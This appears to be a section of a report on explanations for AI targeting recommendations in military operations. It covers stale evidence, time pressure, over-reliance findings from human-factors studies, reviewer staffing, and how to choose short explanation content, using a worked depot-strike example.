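Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, whose husky example Wood borrows, is the best-known advocate of inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Such a model might give the compound two points for parked lorries and one for a guarded gate, and subtract three if the newest image is more than a year old. Anyone can read the rule, and it is a faithful explanation because the model uses that same rule to calculate the score.

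This suits tasks where the inputs are already facts in a table. The planner's ranking of aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, for example, does not need a neural network. The points system for the compound, however, runs into the limit of rule-based systems that the ICRC describes. Something must first find the lorries in the picture, and nobody has a readable list of rules for recognising a lorry from above in any light.

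Researchers have built partly interpretable models for images and text. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to map how much each small patch of a picture contributes to its output. These maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the network, as they should. For text, DeYoung and colleagues describe pairs of models in which one selects a few passages and the other sees only those passages. The operator then knows which words the second model used, but not why it concluded from them that the site was military. Young describes a method that has a language model translate a question into a program and then runs the program. This makes the reasoning checkable, but the method does not work for open-ended questions that can't be expressed as code.

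These designs are worth using where they perform well enough, because they remove one source of error. They would have saved the grain merchant only if somebody had also thought to include the date.

### When a faithful explanation still misleads

An explanation of the depot label can go wrong because it misreports what the model relied on, or because the model and the explanation both depend on an outdated record. An operator also has to distinguish an outdated record from an ordinary model error, in which the label was already wrong on the day the photograph was taken.

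| What is wrong | In the depot example | Score when a tester covers the sheds and lorries | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation misreports the model | It names the sheds and lorries, but the software relied on the gravel | Hardly changes | The removal test |
| The model misreads the image | The sheds already held grain on the day of the photograph | Falls sharply | A closer look at the image, or another source from that time |
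| The record is out of date | The army left a year after the photograph | Falls sharply | The date, and then a new image |

Engineers can work on the first two problems by improving the explanation method or retraining the model. Neither would help with the third, because the software correctly recognised a depot and correctly reported why. An analyst who opens the image will see the sheds and lorries exactly where the explanation indicates, and may approve the strike with more confidence.

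A rationale therefore needs to come with information about the evidence itself:

- The date on which a sensor collected each piece of evidence. The date on which somebody last edited the database is a poor substitute, because a clerk may correct the spelling of a place name without looking at the place.
- The number of independent sources. Five reports that all rely on one satellite image count as one. Probasco and colleagues warn that a single sensor can flood a system with data and lead both people and computers to give it too much weight.
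- What is missing, including any sensor that has not covered the site recently and any database the system could not search. "No later image exists" and "nobody looked for a later image" call for different responses.
- What the score measures. Probasco and colleagues suggest replacing a claim such as "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement of how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past. For the depot, the screen could state that 90 percent measures how closely a three-year-old image matches known depots.

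The software should copy these facts directly from the image files and search logs. If a language model writes them as part of its rationale, it may fail to mention that a source is missing, just as it fails to mention a hint. The files can also be wrong, and some will have no date. For those without a date, the screen should show "date unknown", because a blank space is easy to overlook.

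## What happens to checking when time is short?

Printing an image's date beside the label helps only a commander who has time to read it and think about what may have changed since. People who are short of time generally examine less evidence and rely more on the advice they are given. In experiments, this has sometimes made their decisions worse and sometimes better, depending largely on how good the system was compared with the people using it.

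### Deadline, rate and interruptions

Tempo is both how often recommendations arrive and how much time is allowed for each decision, and the two can change independently. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used a naval game in which players received recommendations from two AI advisers once a minute and had 30 seconds to divide five aircraft between attack and defence. If the recommendations had come every two minutes with the same 30-second limit, players would have had no more time to check each one.

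Frequent recommendations can also create a deadline, even with no countdown on the screen. If a recommendation arrives every minute and a proper check takes 90 seconds, an officer who checks them all properly will be 20 behind after an hour. The officer must then let the backlog grow, skip some checks or shorten them all.

Interruptions from other tasks leave an operator less time to check a recommendation than the deadline allows. An operator who has two minutes to make a decision and spends 80 seconds on a radio call has 40 seconds left, and some of that goes to remembering where they were in the check. The joystick task in Skitka's simulator competed for attention in a similar way.

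The enemy controls some of these pressures. An incoming missile limits the time available to respond, and an attack by fifty drones produces more warnings than an attack by five. Designers and commanders control others. Software that displays every detection scoring above 60 percent will send operators more recommendations than software with an 80 percent threshold. A countdown may show the time until a missile arrives, or a deadline that headquarters has chosen. Headquarters also decides whether the person checking targets has to answer the radio.

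A system with a time limit also needs a rule for what happens when the operator doesn't answer in time. In the luggage-screening experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), a missing answer counted as "no threat". If a system fires unless the operator vetoes it, running out of time has the same effect as approval.

### What a shorter deadline does

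In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall, so it may still help an operator who has only 12 seconds, but it did not remove the harm done by the shorter limit.

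A later study of the same kind of task, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had 73 students choose between two vehicles on a map in 150 missions. Greater transparency did not make them more accurate, but they decided faster. That would be useful when time is short, unless they were faster because they checked less.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how often people followed bad advice. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying written rules to each patient's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, one that worked but was not the best 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, half worked for 20 minutes with no clock. The others saw the time left in the session and a 60-second countdown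 for each patient, though they could continue after it reached zero. Some participants saw the advice from the start, while others had to give their own answer first.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy, advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Over-reliance, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
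| Average time, advice shown first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Average time, own answer first | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

When the advice came first, the timers increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only three. People in a hurry did much worse without the AI, so following its advice more often prevented many errors. An armed force that tracked only the share of correct decisions might conclude that the faster pace had done very little harm.

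The over-reliance figures also count times when people accepted a medicine that worked but was not the best. Participants could easily confirm that such a medicine was acceptable, and might then stop looking for a better one. The 59 percent therefore does not measure how often they prescribed a wrong medicine on the AI's advice. The military equivalent of accepting a second-best medicine might be sending an aircraft that can do the job but is not the nearest, which is a much less serious mistake than bombing a grain store.

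Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice that was right half the time. Some participants also saw highlighted words or an explanation written by ChatGPT. Without pressure, the written explanations made participants more likely to switch to right advice after a wrong first answer (measured by the RAIR) and to keep a right answer against wrong advice (the RSR). When participants had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, both rates fell significantly in the group with written explanations.

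Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to people relying more on the AI. But greater reliance alone would lower the RSR and raise the RAIR, because people would accept more wrong advice and more right advice. The fall in both rates suggests that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent explanation for either answer, so participants needed time to compare the explanation's claims with the review.

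People also rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds on average when the limit was 30. Swaroop and colleagues' participants likewise averaged 41 seconds when the timer recommended 60, although they also wanted to treat as many patients as possible. A visible countdown can apparently make people decide faster than the deadline requires.

Higher stakes slowed participants down but hardly changed their accuracy. When they stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice. Even without pressure, people are only slightly better than chance at recognising fake reviews, which may be why extra thought helped so little. An image analyst with relevant training might benefit more from it.

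### How far people move towards the advice

Military advice is not always a yes-or-no matter. A system may estimate how many people are in a building, for example, and an officer may adjust their own estimate without adopting the system's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this kind of partial reliance with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did so again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as follows, ignoring minus signs:

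reliance = (final − first estimate) ÷ [(final − AI's estimate) + (final − first estimate)]

Suppose an expert first estimates 20 percent and the AI estimates 60 percent. Reliance is 0 if the expert stays at 20, 0.5 if the expert moves to 40, and 1 if the expert adopts the AI's figure. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In this example, those averages correspond to final estimates of 39.2 and 41.6 percent.

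That is a small shift, and some of it may not be reliance on the AI. The formula counts any change as movement towards the AI, even a change in the opposite direction. An expert who ignored the AI and estimated 12 percent the second time would score 0.14. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which could raise the score. In a separate statistical model, the AI's estimate also had more weight under time pressure (0.48, compared with 0.41) and the expert's own first estimate had less, but inconsistent first estimates could contribute to that result too.

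The countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often. The AI led them from the right side of an important threshold for DNA testing to the wrong side in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

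Time pressure may also affect work that takes hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 software developers one or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. A language model estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI, and the score is the fraction of those steps that the tools saved. For example, a job that would take 20 steps by hand and takes 12 with AI scores 0.4. The average score was 0.308 with four hours and 0.451 with one. Developers with less time reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less.

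The groups of developers did not differ significantly in the share of AI-written code they kept or in their own ratings of mental effort. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the difference in scores to validate their measure, so the study is better evidence that the measure works than that time pressure increases reliance. Developers with higher scores generally remembered less about how their own programs worked, although some who used AI to learn did well on both. Staff officers who have an AI system draft a plan in a hurry may likewise not know the plan well enough to notice its errors.

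### Seeing the case before the advice

Anchoring is one explanation for why time pressure makes people follow advice more. If people start from the AI's answer and gradually move away from it as they think, a deadline stops them while they are still close to it. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time helped people move away from an AI's recommendation and use their own knowledge.

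Answering before seeing the advice gives people their own answer as a starting point, and this seems to help most when they have the least time. In the alien task, answering first reduced over-reliance from 59 to 44 percent with timers but made no significant difference without them. It also took 14 seconds longer per patient.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help everyone equally. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well. In another group, who worked with timers and received different kinds of help from one patient to the next, those who over-relied more scored 55 percent on hard cases when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they answered first. The others were about as accurate either way, so answering first only slowed them down. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that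 a deliberate delay would slow careful operators down without improving their decisions.

Shortening the time before the advice may also affect reliance differently from shortening the time after it. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in a study by Cao and colleagues, less time to examine the case did not consistently increase reliance, while less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, give a nearly opposite summary of research on the same question, in which too little time with the case increases reliance and enough time after the advice reduces blind acceptance.

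Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what people have to do to accept the advice. Someone who has already entered an answer can keep it when time runs out, but someone who sees the AI's answer already selected has to act to reject it. The same shortage of time could therefore reduce reliance on the AI with the first design and increase it with the second.

### When time pressure makes little difference or helps

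In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.7 percent of cases after a two-second look and in 14.8 percent after a ten-second look. But they may have been no more willing to follow the system after the shorter look, because they also made more mistakes in their first answers, so the system's decision differed from theirs more often.

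Participants did not accept significantly more system errors when they had less time to look at the faces. After they saw the system's answer, their accuracy on the face pairs it got wrong fell by 44 percent with a two-second limit, 45 percent with five seconds and 31 percent with ten. The system made only two errors at each time limit, too few for a reliable comparison. Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with easier faces, but none of the effects was significant.

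Time pressure can improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did at least as well as the aid. The later paper found less benefit, as its title indicates. By contrast, Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey (2020) in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

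Some of these differences come from how well people do the task alone. Hua and colleagues' participants were right 65 percent of the time before seeing the system's answer and 79 percent afterwards, so following a system that was right 92 percent of the time would usually help them. In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's luggage task, people were right about 90 percent of the time with ten seconds per bag and 84 percent with five. An aid that was right 85 percent of the time did not help, because it was no better than they were. With less time, people uncovered less of the image before declaring a bag safe.

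When a system is excellent, time pressure may lead its users to make more correct decisions because they overrule it less often. This does not mean that they will catch more of its errors.

### How many people would a real check need?

In a hypothetical operation, a system produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours. That is the full working time of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, with seven on duty at any moment.

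| Time for each review | Total time for 1,000 | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 0.35 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 2.1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 31 |

Twenty-one people would be enough only if recommendations arrived evenly and nobody took a break. The seven on duty would be busy 99 percent of the time, so a burst of recommendations would create a backlog they could hardly ever clear. If each review were interrupted twice, for two minutes each time, and the reviewer needed another minute to refocus after each interruption, every review would take 16 minutes and the force would need 34 people. If all 1,000 recommendations arrived in one hour and needed an answer within that hour, the force would need 167 reviewers at once.

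The time available for each check can also be calculated from staffing. A force that assigns ten people, each working eight hours, to 1,000 recommendations a day gives them at most 4.8 minutes for each one, whatever its written procedures require. Staffing decisions are easy to overlook as a cause of poor checking because nobody in the operations room experiences them as a deadline.

The number of drones also limits checking. If every site needs a drone that takes 15 minutes to arrive, the outbound flights alone add up to 250 hours, enough to keep more than ten drones in the air for a full day. Without more drones, additional staff would spend most of their time looking at old images.

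Few forces would examine every recommendation equally closely. If reviewers could check 900 of them in one minute each and spend half an hour on each of the other 100, the work would take 65 hours, or about eight people working eight hours each. But they would have to choose the right 100, and the system's confidence score would be a poor guide, since the outdated depot label scored 90 percent. Reviewers would have found that label by sorting the recommendations by the age of their newest image.

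### When is speed worth the risk?

The military argument for speed is that a late decision can also kill, for example when a missile hits a crew that is still checking the warning. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, notes that seconds matter in missile defence and operations against drones, and that commanders may have to act faster than traditional procedures allow. Mackiewicz also warns that AI can speed up crises and leave fewer opportunities to calm them, and wants a person to verify lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die.

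Whether a check is worth the delay depends on what the delay costs. Suppose that 20 percent of recommendations to strike are wrong and that a ten-minute check catches three quarters of the errors without rejecting any right ones. The check then prevents a wrong strike in 15 percent of cases. In the 80 percent of cases where the recommendation is right, the delay may cost the chance to act. The check is worthwhile if

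0.15 × harm of a wrong strike > 0.80 × chance that the delay loses the target × harm of losing it.

The table applies this to three tasks, using invented chances of losing the target.

| Task | Who sets the deadline | Chance that a ten-minute delay loses the target | The check is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile | The attacker | 100% | 5.3 times the harm of failing to stop it |
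| Striking a mobile launcher | Mostly its crew | 30% | 1.6 times the harm of letting it escape |
| Striking a depot, planned days ahead | Mostly the force planning the strike | 1% | 0.05 times the harm of leaving it for now |

The case for speed is strongest in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 30 kilometres away, reaches a ship in 100 seconds. If the crew must fire before it comes within 12 kilometres, they have 60 seconds. They may still be able to spend 20 of those seconds comparing the object's speed and height with those of an airliner. Most of the checking has to happen earlier, when engineers test the system and the crew learn which civilian flights to expect.

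Short checks should probably also be well rehearsed. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart emergency under stress. They still carried out practised checklist steps, but they performed worse overall, communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. A crew may similarly remember to read the height and speed but have more trouble working out why one of them looks wrong.

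For a mobile launcher, whether the check is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that the launcher will leave, which an officer who wants to strike may overestimate. Letting it escape can also do great harm, because it may fire on a town an hour later. A drone that follows the launcher during the check helps with both problems. If the drone reduces the chance of losing the launcher from 30 to 5 percent, the check is worthwhile even if a wrong strike does only 0.27 times as much harm as letting the launcher escape. A force that wants to act quickly and keep the check may benefit more from another drone than from faster approvals.

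Quick checks are hardest to justify when strikes on fixed sites are planned days ahead. Planners may want to hit hundreds of sites in the same hour to achieve surprise, but reviewers can do most of the checking over the preceding weeks and use the last day to look for changes. Delay can matter, because an army may use or move the ammunition in a depot in the meantime, but the building will still be there after a ten-minute check.

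However, the same people may handle all of these tasks, and they may not slow down when they have time. In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 participants alternate between five-minute periods with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept working quickly after the timer was gone. Officers who spend the morning on mobile launchers may examine a depot just as quickly in the afternoon, even with days to decide.

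## How short can an explanation be and still be enough?

An officer who has spent the morning on mobile launchers, and is still working at that pace, may give an explanation only a few seconds. Whether the few facts they can read in that time are enough depends on whether the facts are meant to explain the recommendation or to help the officer check it. They fully explain it if, given those facts, the software would have made the same recommendation whatever else was in the picture. But they are enough for a check if they are much more likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. "Two long sheds and rows of parked lorries" can fully explain why the software labelled a site a depot, yet be almost useless for checking the label, because the old image shows the sheds and lorries whether or not the army has since left.

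### Enough to account for the output

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a sufficient reason as a set of facts that, once fixed, keeps the output the same whatever values the remaining facts take. A complicated model may need a very long list to meet this condition, so researchers often use a looser one that requires only a high probability:

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

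Here *x* is the case at hand, *f* is the software and *S* is the chosen set of facts. The other case, *z*, is drawn at random from the cases that share the facts in *S* with *x*. The list is long enough if the software gives *z* the same label as *x* with probability at least δ, for example 90 percent. Anchors, an explanation method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, uses this idea. If δ is 100 percent, the formula becomes the strict condition. A strict list with nothing redundant in it is usually called a "prime implicant" or "abductive" explanation (*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, 2022).

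Suppose a simple program labels a site as a depot if it finds at least two of four features: long sheds, rows of lorries, a fence and fuel tanks. The compound has sheds, lorries and a fence, but no fuel tanks. "Long sheds and rows of lorries" fully explains the label, because the program would give the same answer whether or not it found a fence or fuel tanks. "Long sheds and a fence" would also fully explain it.

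A looser standard allows an even shorter list. Suppose that, among sites with long sheds, half have rows of lorries, 60 percent have a fence and half have fuel tanks, each independently of the others. Then 10 percent have none of these (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), and the program labels the other 90 percent as depots. If δ is 90 percent, "long sheds" is enough on its own. Adding the true statement "no fuel tanks" lowers the probability of a depot label to 80 percent, so the longer list fails the test. Bassan and colleagues show that, in general, adding a fact to a list that passes can make it fail.

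A search for the shortest list therefore tends to leave out facts that count against the label, and a commander may need those facts. The list could never include the age of the image, because the program in the example does not use it.

A list with nothing redundant in it may still not be the shortest. If the program also accepted an army emblem on a roof as proof, and the compound had one, "long sheds and rows of lorries" would still contain nothing redundant, but "army emblem" would be shorter. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the shortest list is generally harder to compute. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. A supplier who promises the shortest possible explanation of a neural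 network's output is probably offering an approximation.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) instead starts by limiting the number of facts, because a size limit is easy to choose, and then looks for the best set within that limit. The designer of a military screen faces much the same problem but needs a different measure of which set is best.

### Enough to check the recommendation

A fact helps with checking to the extent that it is likelier when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. It changes the odds that the recommendation is right as follows:

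odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the fact if right ÷ chance of the fact if wrong)

Suppose that nine out of ten depot labels are right, which gives odds of 9 to 1. A recent patrol report of grain deliveries exists for 2 percent of the right labels and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so it is 20 times more likely when the label is wrong. The four-word note "Grain deliveries last month" therefore lowers the odds to 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45 to 1, and the probability that the label is right from 90 to about 31 percent, even though the software did not use this information to produce the label. Mentioning the long sheds leaves the probability at about 90 percent, because they appear in nearly every image that the software labels as a depot, whether or not the label is right.

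How strong a fact must be to change the decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a wrong approval does *c* times as much harm as a wrong rejection, approving is the better choice only while the odds that the recommendation is right are above *c* to 1. If those odds start at 9 to 1 and *c* is 3, a fact changes the decision if it is more than three times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the fact must be more than nine times as likely.

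If *c* is 27, the evidence the commander has before reading the explanation does not justify approving the strike. The explanation could then justify approval only if it contained something more than three times as likely to appear when the label is right as when it is wrong, such as army vehicles in a new image. So for the gravest decisions, a short explanation with nothing alarming in it is not enough.

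A commander can multiply the effects of several facts only if the facts are independent. An armed force will rarely know exactly how much more often a fact appears with wrong recommendations than with right ones, but it can estimate this by counting past cases. Even a rough count can distinguish a fact that is 20 times more likely to appear with a wrong recommendation from one that is equally likely to appear with either.

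### What extra length costs

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people take to use different kinds of explanation. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants read rules that a supposed AI system used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody had prior knowledge of. The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's conclusion, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred.

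Each extra line added about 1 second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each extra term about 2 seconds. These effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept added about 6 seconds in both settings. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out where it was needed than when the rules defined a name for it and then used the name. Repeating terms made no significant difference.

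Word count is a poor measure of how long an explanation takes to read. "TOR 3Y" is shorter on screen than "newest image is three years old", but an operator who has to recall that TOR means "time of report" may need longer to understand it.

None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this is why the difficulty showed up as extra time. An officer with a fixed deadline cannot take extra time, so the same difficulty might lead to mistakes instead.

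The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people catch errors. In the task called verification, participants only had to decide whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether it was good. Participants were also asked whether the answer would change if one observation were different. In the experiment on length, these questions took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the recommendation, and they got them wrong more often. A commander who wonders whether the software would still output "depot" without the lorries is asking this kind of question.

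Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from medical software increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Three levels of transparency

Much of the military research on detail uses a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, explain its three levels:

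- Level 1 covers the situation and the system's goals. For the depot, it might be "strike recommended on vehicle depot".
- Level 2 covers the system's reasoning, such as "two long sheds and rows of lorries".
- Level 3 covers predictions, the likelihood of success and uncertainty, such as "strike likely to destroy both sheds; current use of site uncertain".

The best known support for showing users more comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a group of different uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent, which offered a best and a second-best plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

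Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This is encouraging because the agent, like the software in the depot example, made errors when it lacked an important piece of information. People who can see which factors a plan is based on are more likely to notice that one is missing. But the agent was wrong often enough to keep people alert, which would not be true of a system that is right 99 percent of the time.

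The model is a useful checklist for designers, but it sorts facts by what they describe, not by how well they reveal errors. A screen could have information at all three levels and still omit the image's date, or contain so much that nobody finds the date.

### When one more fact made things worse

Wright and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that a short reason helped people reject bad advice, but a slightly longer one largely undid the benefit. In their first experiment, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for hostile people and answering questions from headquarters. A software agent suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Messages from headquarters about activity along the route contained enough information for participants to spot these six.

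One group of 20 saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw the reason for each suggestion, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how long ago the agent had received the report, for example one, four or six hours.

| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 19% |
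| Suggestion, reason and age of the report | 2.65 | 44% |

Trust was lowest in the group that made the fewest mistakes, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many right suggestions they rejected. The reason therefore seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad instead of just making them suspicious. It probably did this by showing them what to check. A participant who read "possible roadside bomb" could compare that with what headquarters had just reported about the road.

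Wright and colleagues think that the age of the report created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer to the agent. The message gave the age in hours but did not indicate how it affected the report's reliability. A participant who could not tell whether a four-hour-old report of a bomb, for example, was still reliable might well have assumed that the agent had taken the age into account.

This result raises a concern about printing an image's date beside its label. The two cases differ, since a few hours may or may not matter for a convoy, while three years is plainly a long time for a building that people use. Even so, a screen should probably show both the date and what it implies, as in "three years old, current use unknown". Wright and colleagues did not test such wording, and their groups had only 20 people each, so the size of the setback is uncertain.

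In their second experiment, the map also showed events on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons listed every event and how much weight the agent had given it. Access to the reasons now had little effect on whether people accepted wrong suggestions, perhaps because the map already showed most of what the reasons contained. Information that seemed ambiguous again appeared to encourage people to defer to the agent, and they performed worse and decided faster.

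DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, reviewed five transparency studies and found a similar pattern. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies additional information worsened it. The studies that found this harm all came from Wright's team, so other researchers need to replicate the result.

### Letting operators choose the detail

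People differ in how much they want to read, so a designer might let them choose how much to see. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested this with American intelligence staff. In a preliminary experiment, imagery analysts counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite images. All received a suggested number from a supposed AI system. Half saw only the number, while the others also saw a large table of statistics from six models and had to work out which model was best. Of the 75 analysts, 47 finished. Those with the table averaged 3.9 counting errors, compared with 6.1 for those without it.

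The table cannot have helped analysts by providing evidence, because Hood had invented it and it contained nothing that could help them find a car. The suggested numbers were also random, though correct on average. Perhaps the table made analysts concentrate harder or trust their own count more. They reported relying on the AI somewhat less, but their answers were not measurably further from its suggestions.

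In the main experiment, 124 business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted errors in written passages. Half could choose between the short and the detailed format, and 68 percent of those who made a choice preferred the short one. Whichever format they chose, they were about as accurate as people whom Hood assigned to the detailed format. Of those given a choice, 89 percent finished, compared with 45 percent of those without one. The accuracy comparison therefore covers nearly all of one group but fewer than half of the other, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

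Choosing the format may well keep people engaged, but the study gives no reason to think that the short format is enough for catching bad advice, since people missed no useful evidence by skipping the detailed one. The preference for less detail matters more for design, because if two in three operators choose the short version, it has to contain whatever could change the decision.

### Choosing facts for a fifteen-second check

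Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator has 15 seconds for each explanation and a designer can choose among three items. Tests with planted errors have shown how many errors each item exposes in 1,000 recommendations. The date of the newest image takes 2 seconds to read and exposes 30 errors. The second most likely label takes 4 seconds and exposes 10. A summary of conflicting reports takes 10 seconds and exposes 12.

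| Items shown | Reading time | Errors exposed per 1,000 | Fits in 15 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 seconds | 30 | Yes |
| Second label | 4 seconds | 10 | Yes |
| Summary | 10 seconds | 12 | Yes |
| Date and second label | 6 seconds | 40 | Yes |
| Date and summary | 12 seconds | 42 | Yes |
| Second label and summary | 14 seconds | 22 | Yes |
| All three | 16 seconds | 52 | No |

The date and the summary are the best choice, together exposing 42 errors. With only a few items, the designer can easily find this by comparing every combination. Adding items in order of errors exposed per second of reading would miss it. The date exposes 15 errors per second, the second label 2.5 and the summary 1.2, so the designer would choose the date and the second label and have no room for the summary.

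The totals simply add the gains, which assumes that no two items expose the same error. If the date and summary expose three of the same errors, together they expose 39, and the date and second label become the better pair. Such overlap is likely because old images and conflicting reports often go together. Two items can also expose an error that neither would expose alone. For example, a report that a unit left the area in March means little until the operator sees that the image dates from February. The only reliable way to compare combinations is to test them.

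The date and summary help find two more errors than the date and second label, but they take 6 seconds longer per recommendation, or 100 minutes over 1,000 recommendations. A force could instead use that time for ten checks of ten minutes each, which might find more than two errors if it chose the cases well.

Showing an item can also make operators reject correct recommendations. Suppose the second label leads to 5 such mistakes per 1,000 and the summary to 40. The summary then prevents two more wrong approvals than the second label but causes 35 more wrong rejections. The summary is the better choice only if a wrong approval does more than 17.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

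Better wording may help more than better selection, because all three items would fit in 15 seconds if the designer could make them one second faster to read. If the summary contains one unfamiliar term, and explaining it in place saves the 6 seconds that a new concept added in Lage's experiments, all three items take 10 seconds and expose 52 errors. But operators may not use the full 15 seconds, since Spillner and colleagues' participants often spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. With five seconds, the best choice is the date alone, which still exposes more than half of the errors that all three items would.

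### The depot in one line, three lines and a page

The table gives the explanation of the depot label at three lengths. At four words a second, the single line takes about 4 seconds to read and the three lines about 10.

| Version | What the commander sees | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| One line | Vehicle depot in one image, three years old. No later image found. Current use unknown. | Why the software chose the label, the other possible labels, whether a second source exists and how to find out more |
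| Three lines | Vehicle depot in one image, three years old. No later image found. Current use unknown.<br>Reasons: two long sheds, rows of lorries. Next most likely label: warehouse.<br>No second source. A drone could take a new image in 15 minutes. | The image itself, which archives the software searched, what the 90 percent score measures, the analyst's doubts and any earlier refusal to strike the site |
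| Expandable page | The three lines, followed by the image, every source with its collection date, the archives searched, all labels with their scores, a note on what the scores measure, the analyst's comments and the history of the site on the target list | Anything nobody has recorded, including who is in the sheds today |

A more conventional single line would be "Vehicle depot, 90 percent: two long sheds, rows of lorries". It is slightly shorter and explains the label better, but it would read the same if the army had left. The line in the table gives the date instead of the sheds and lorries, because a commander with four seconds can make better use of it.

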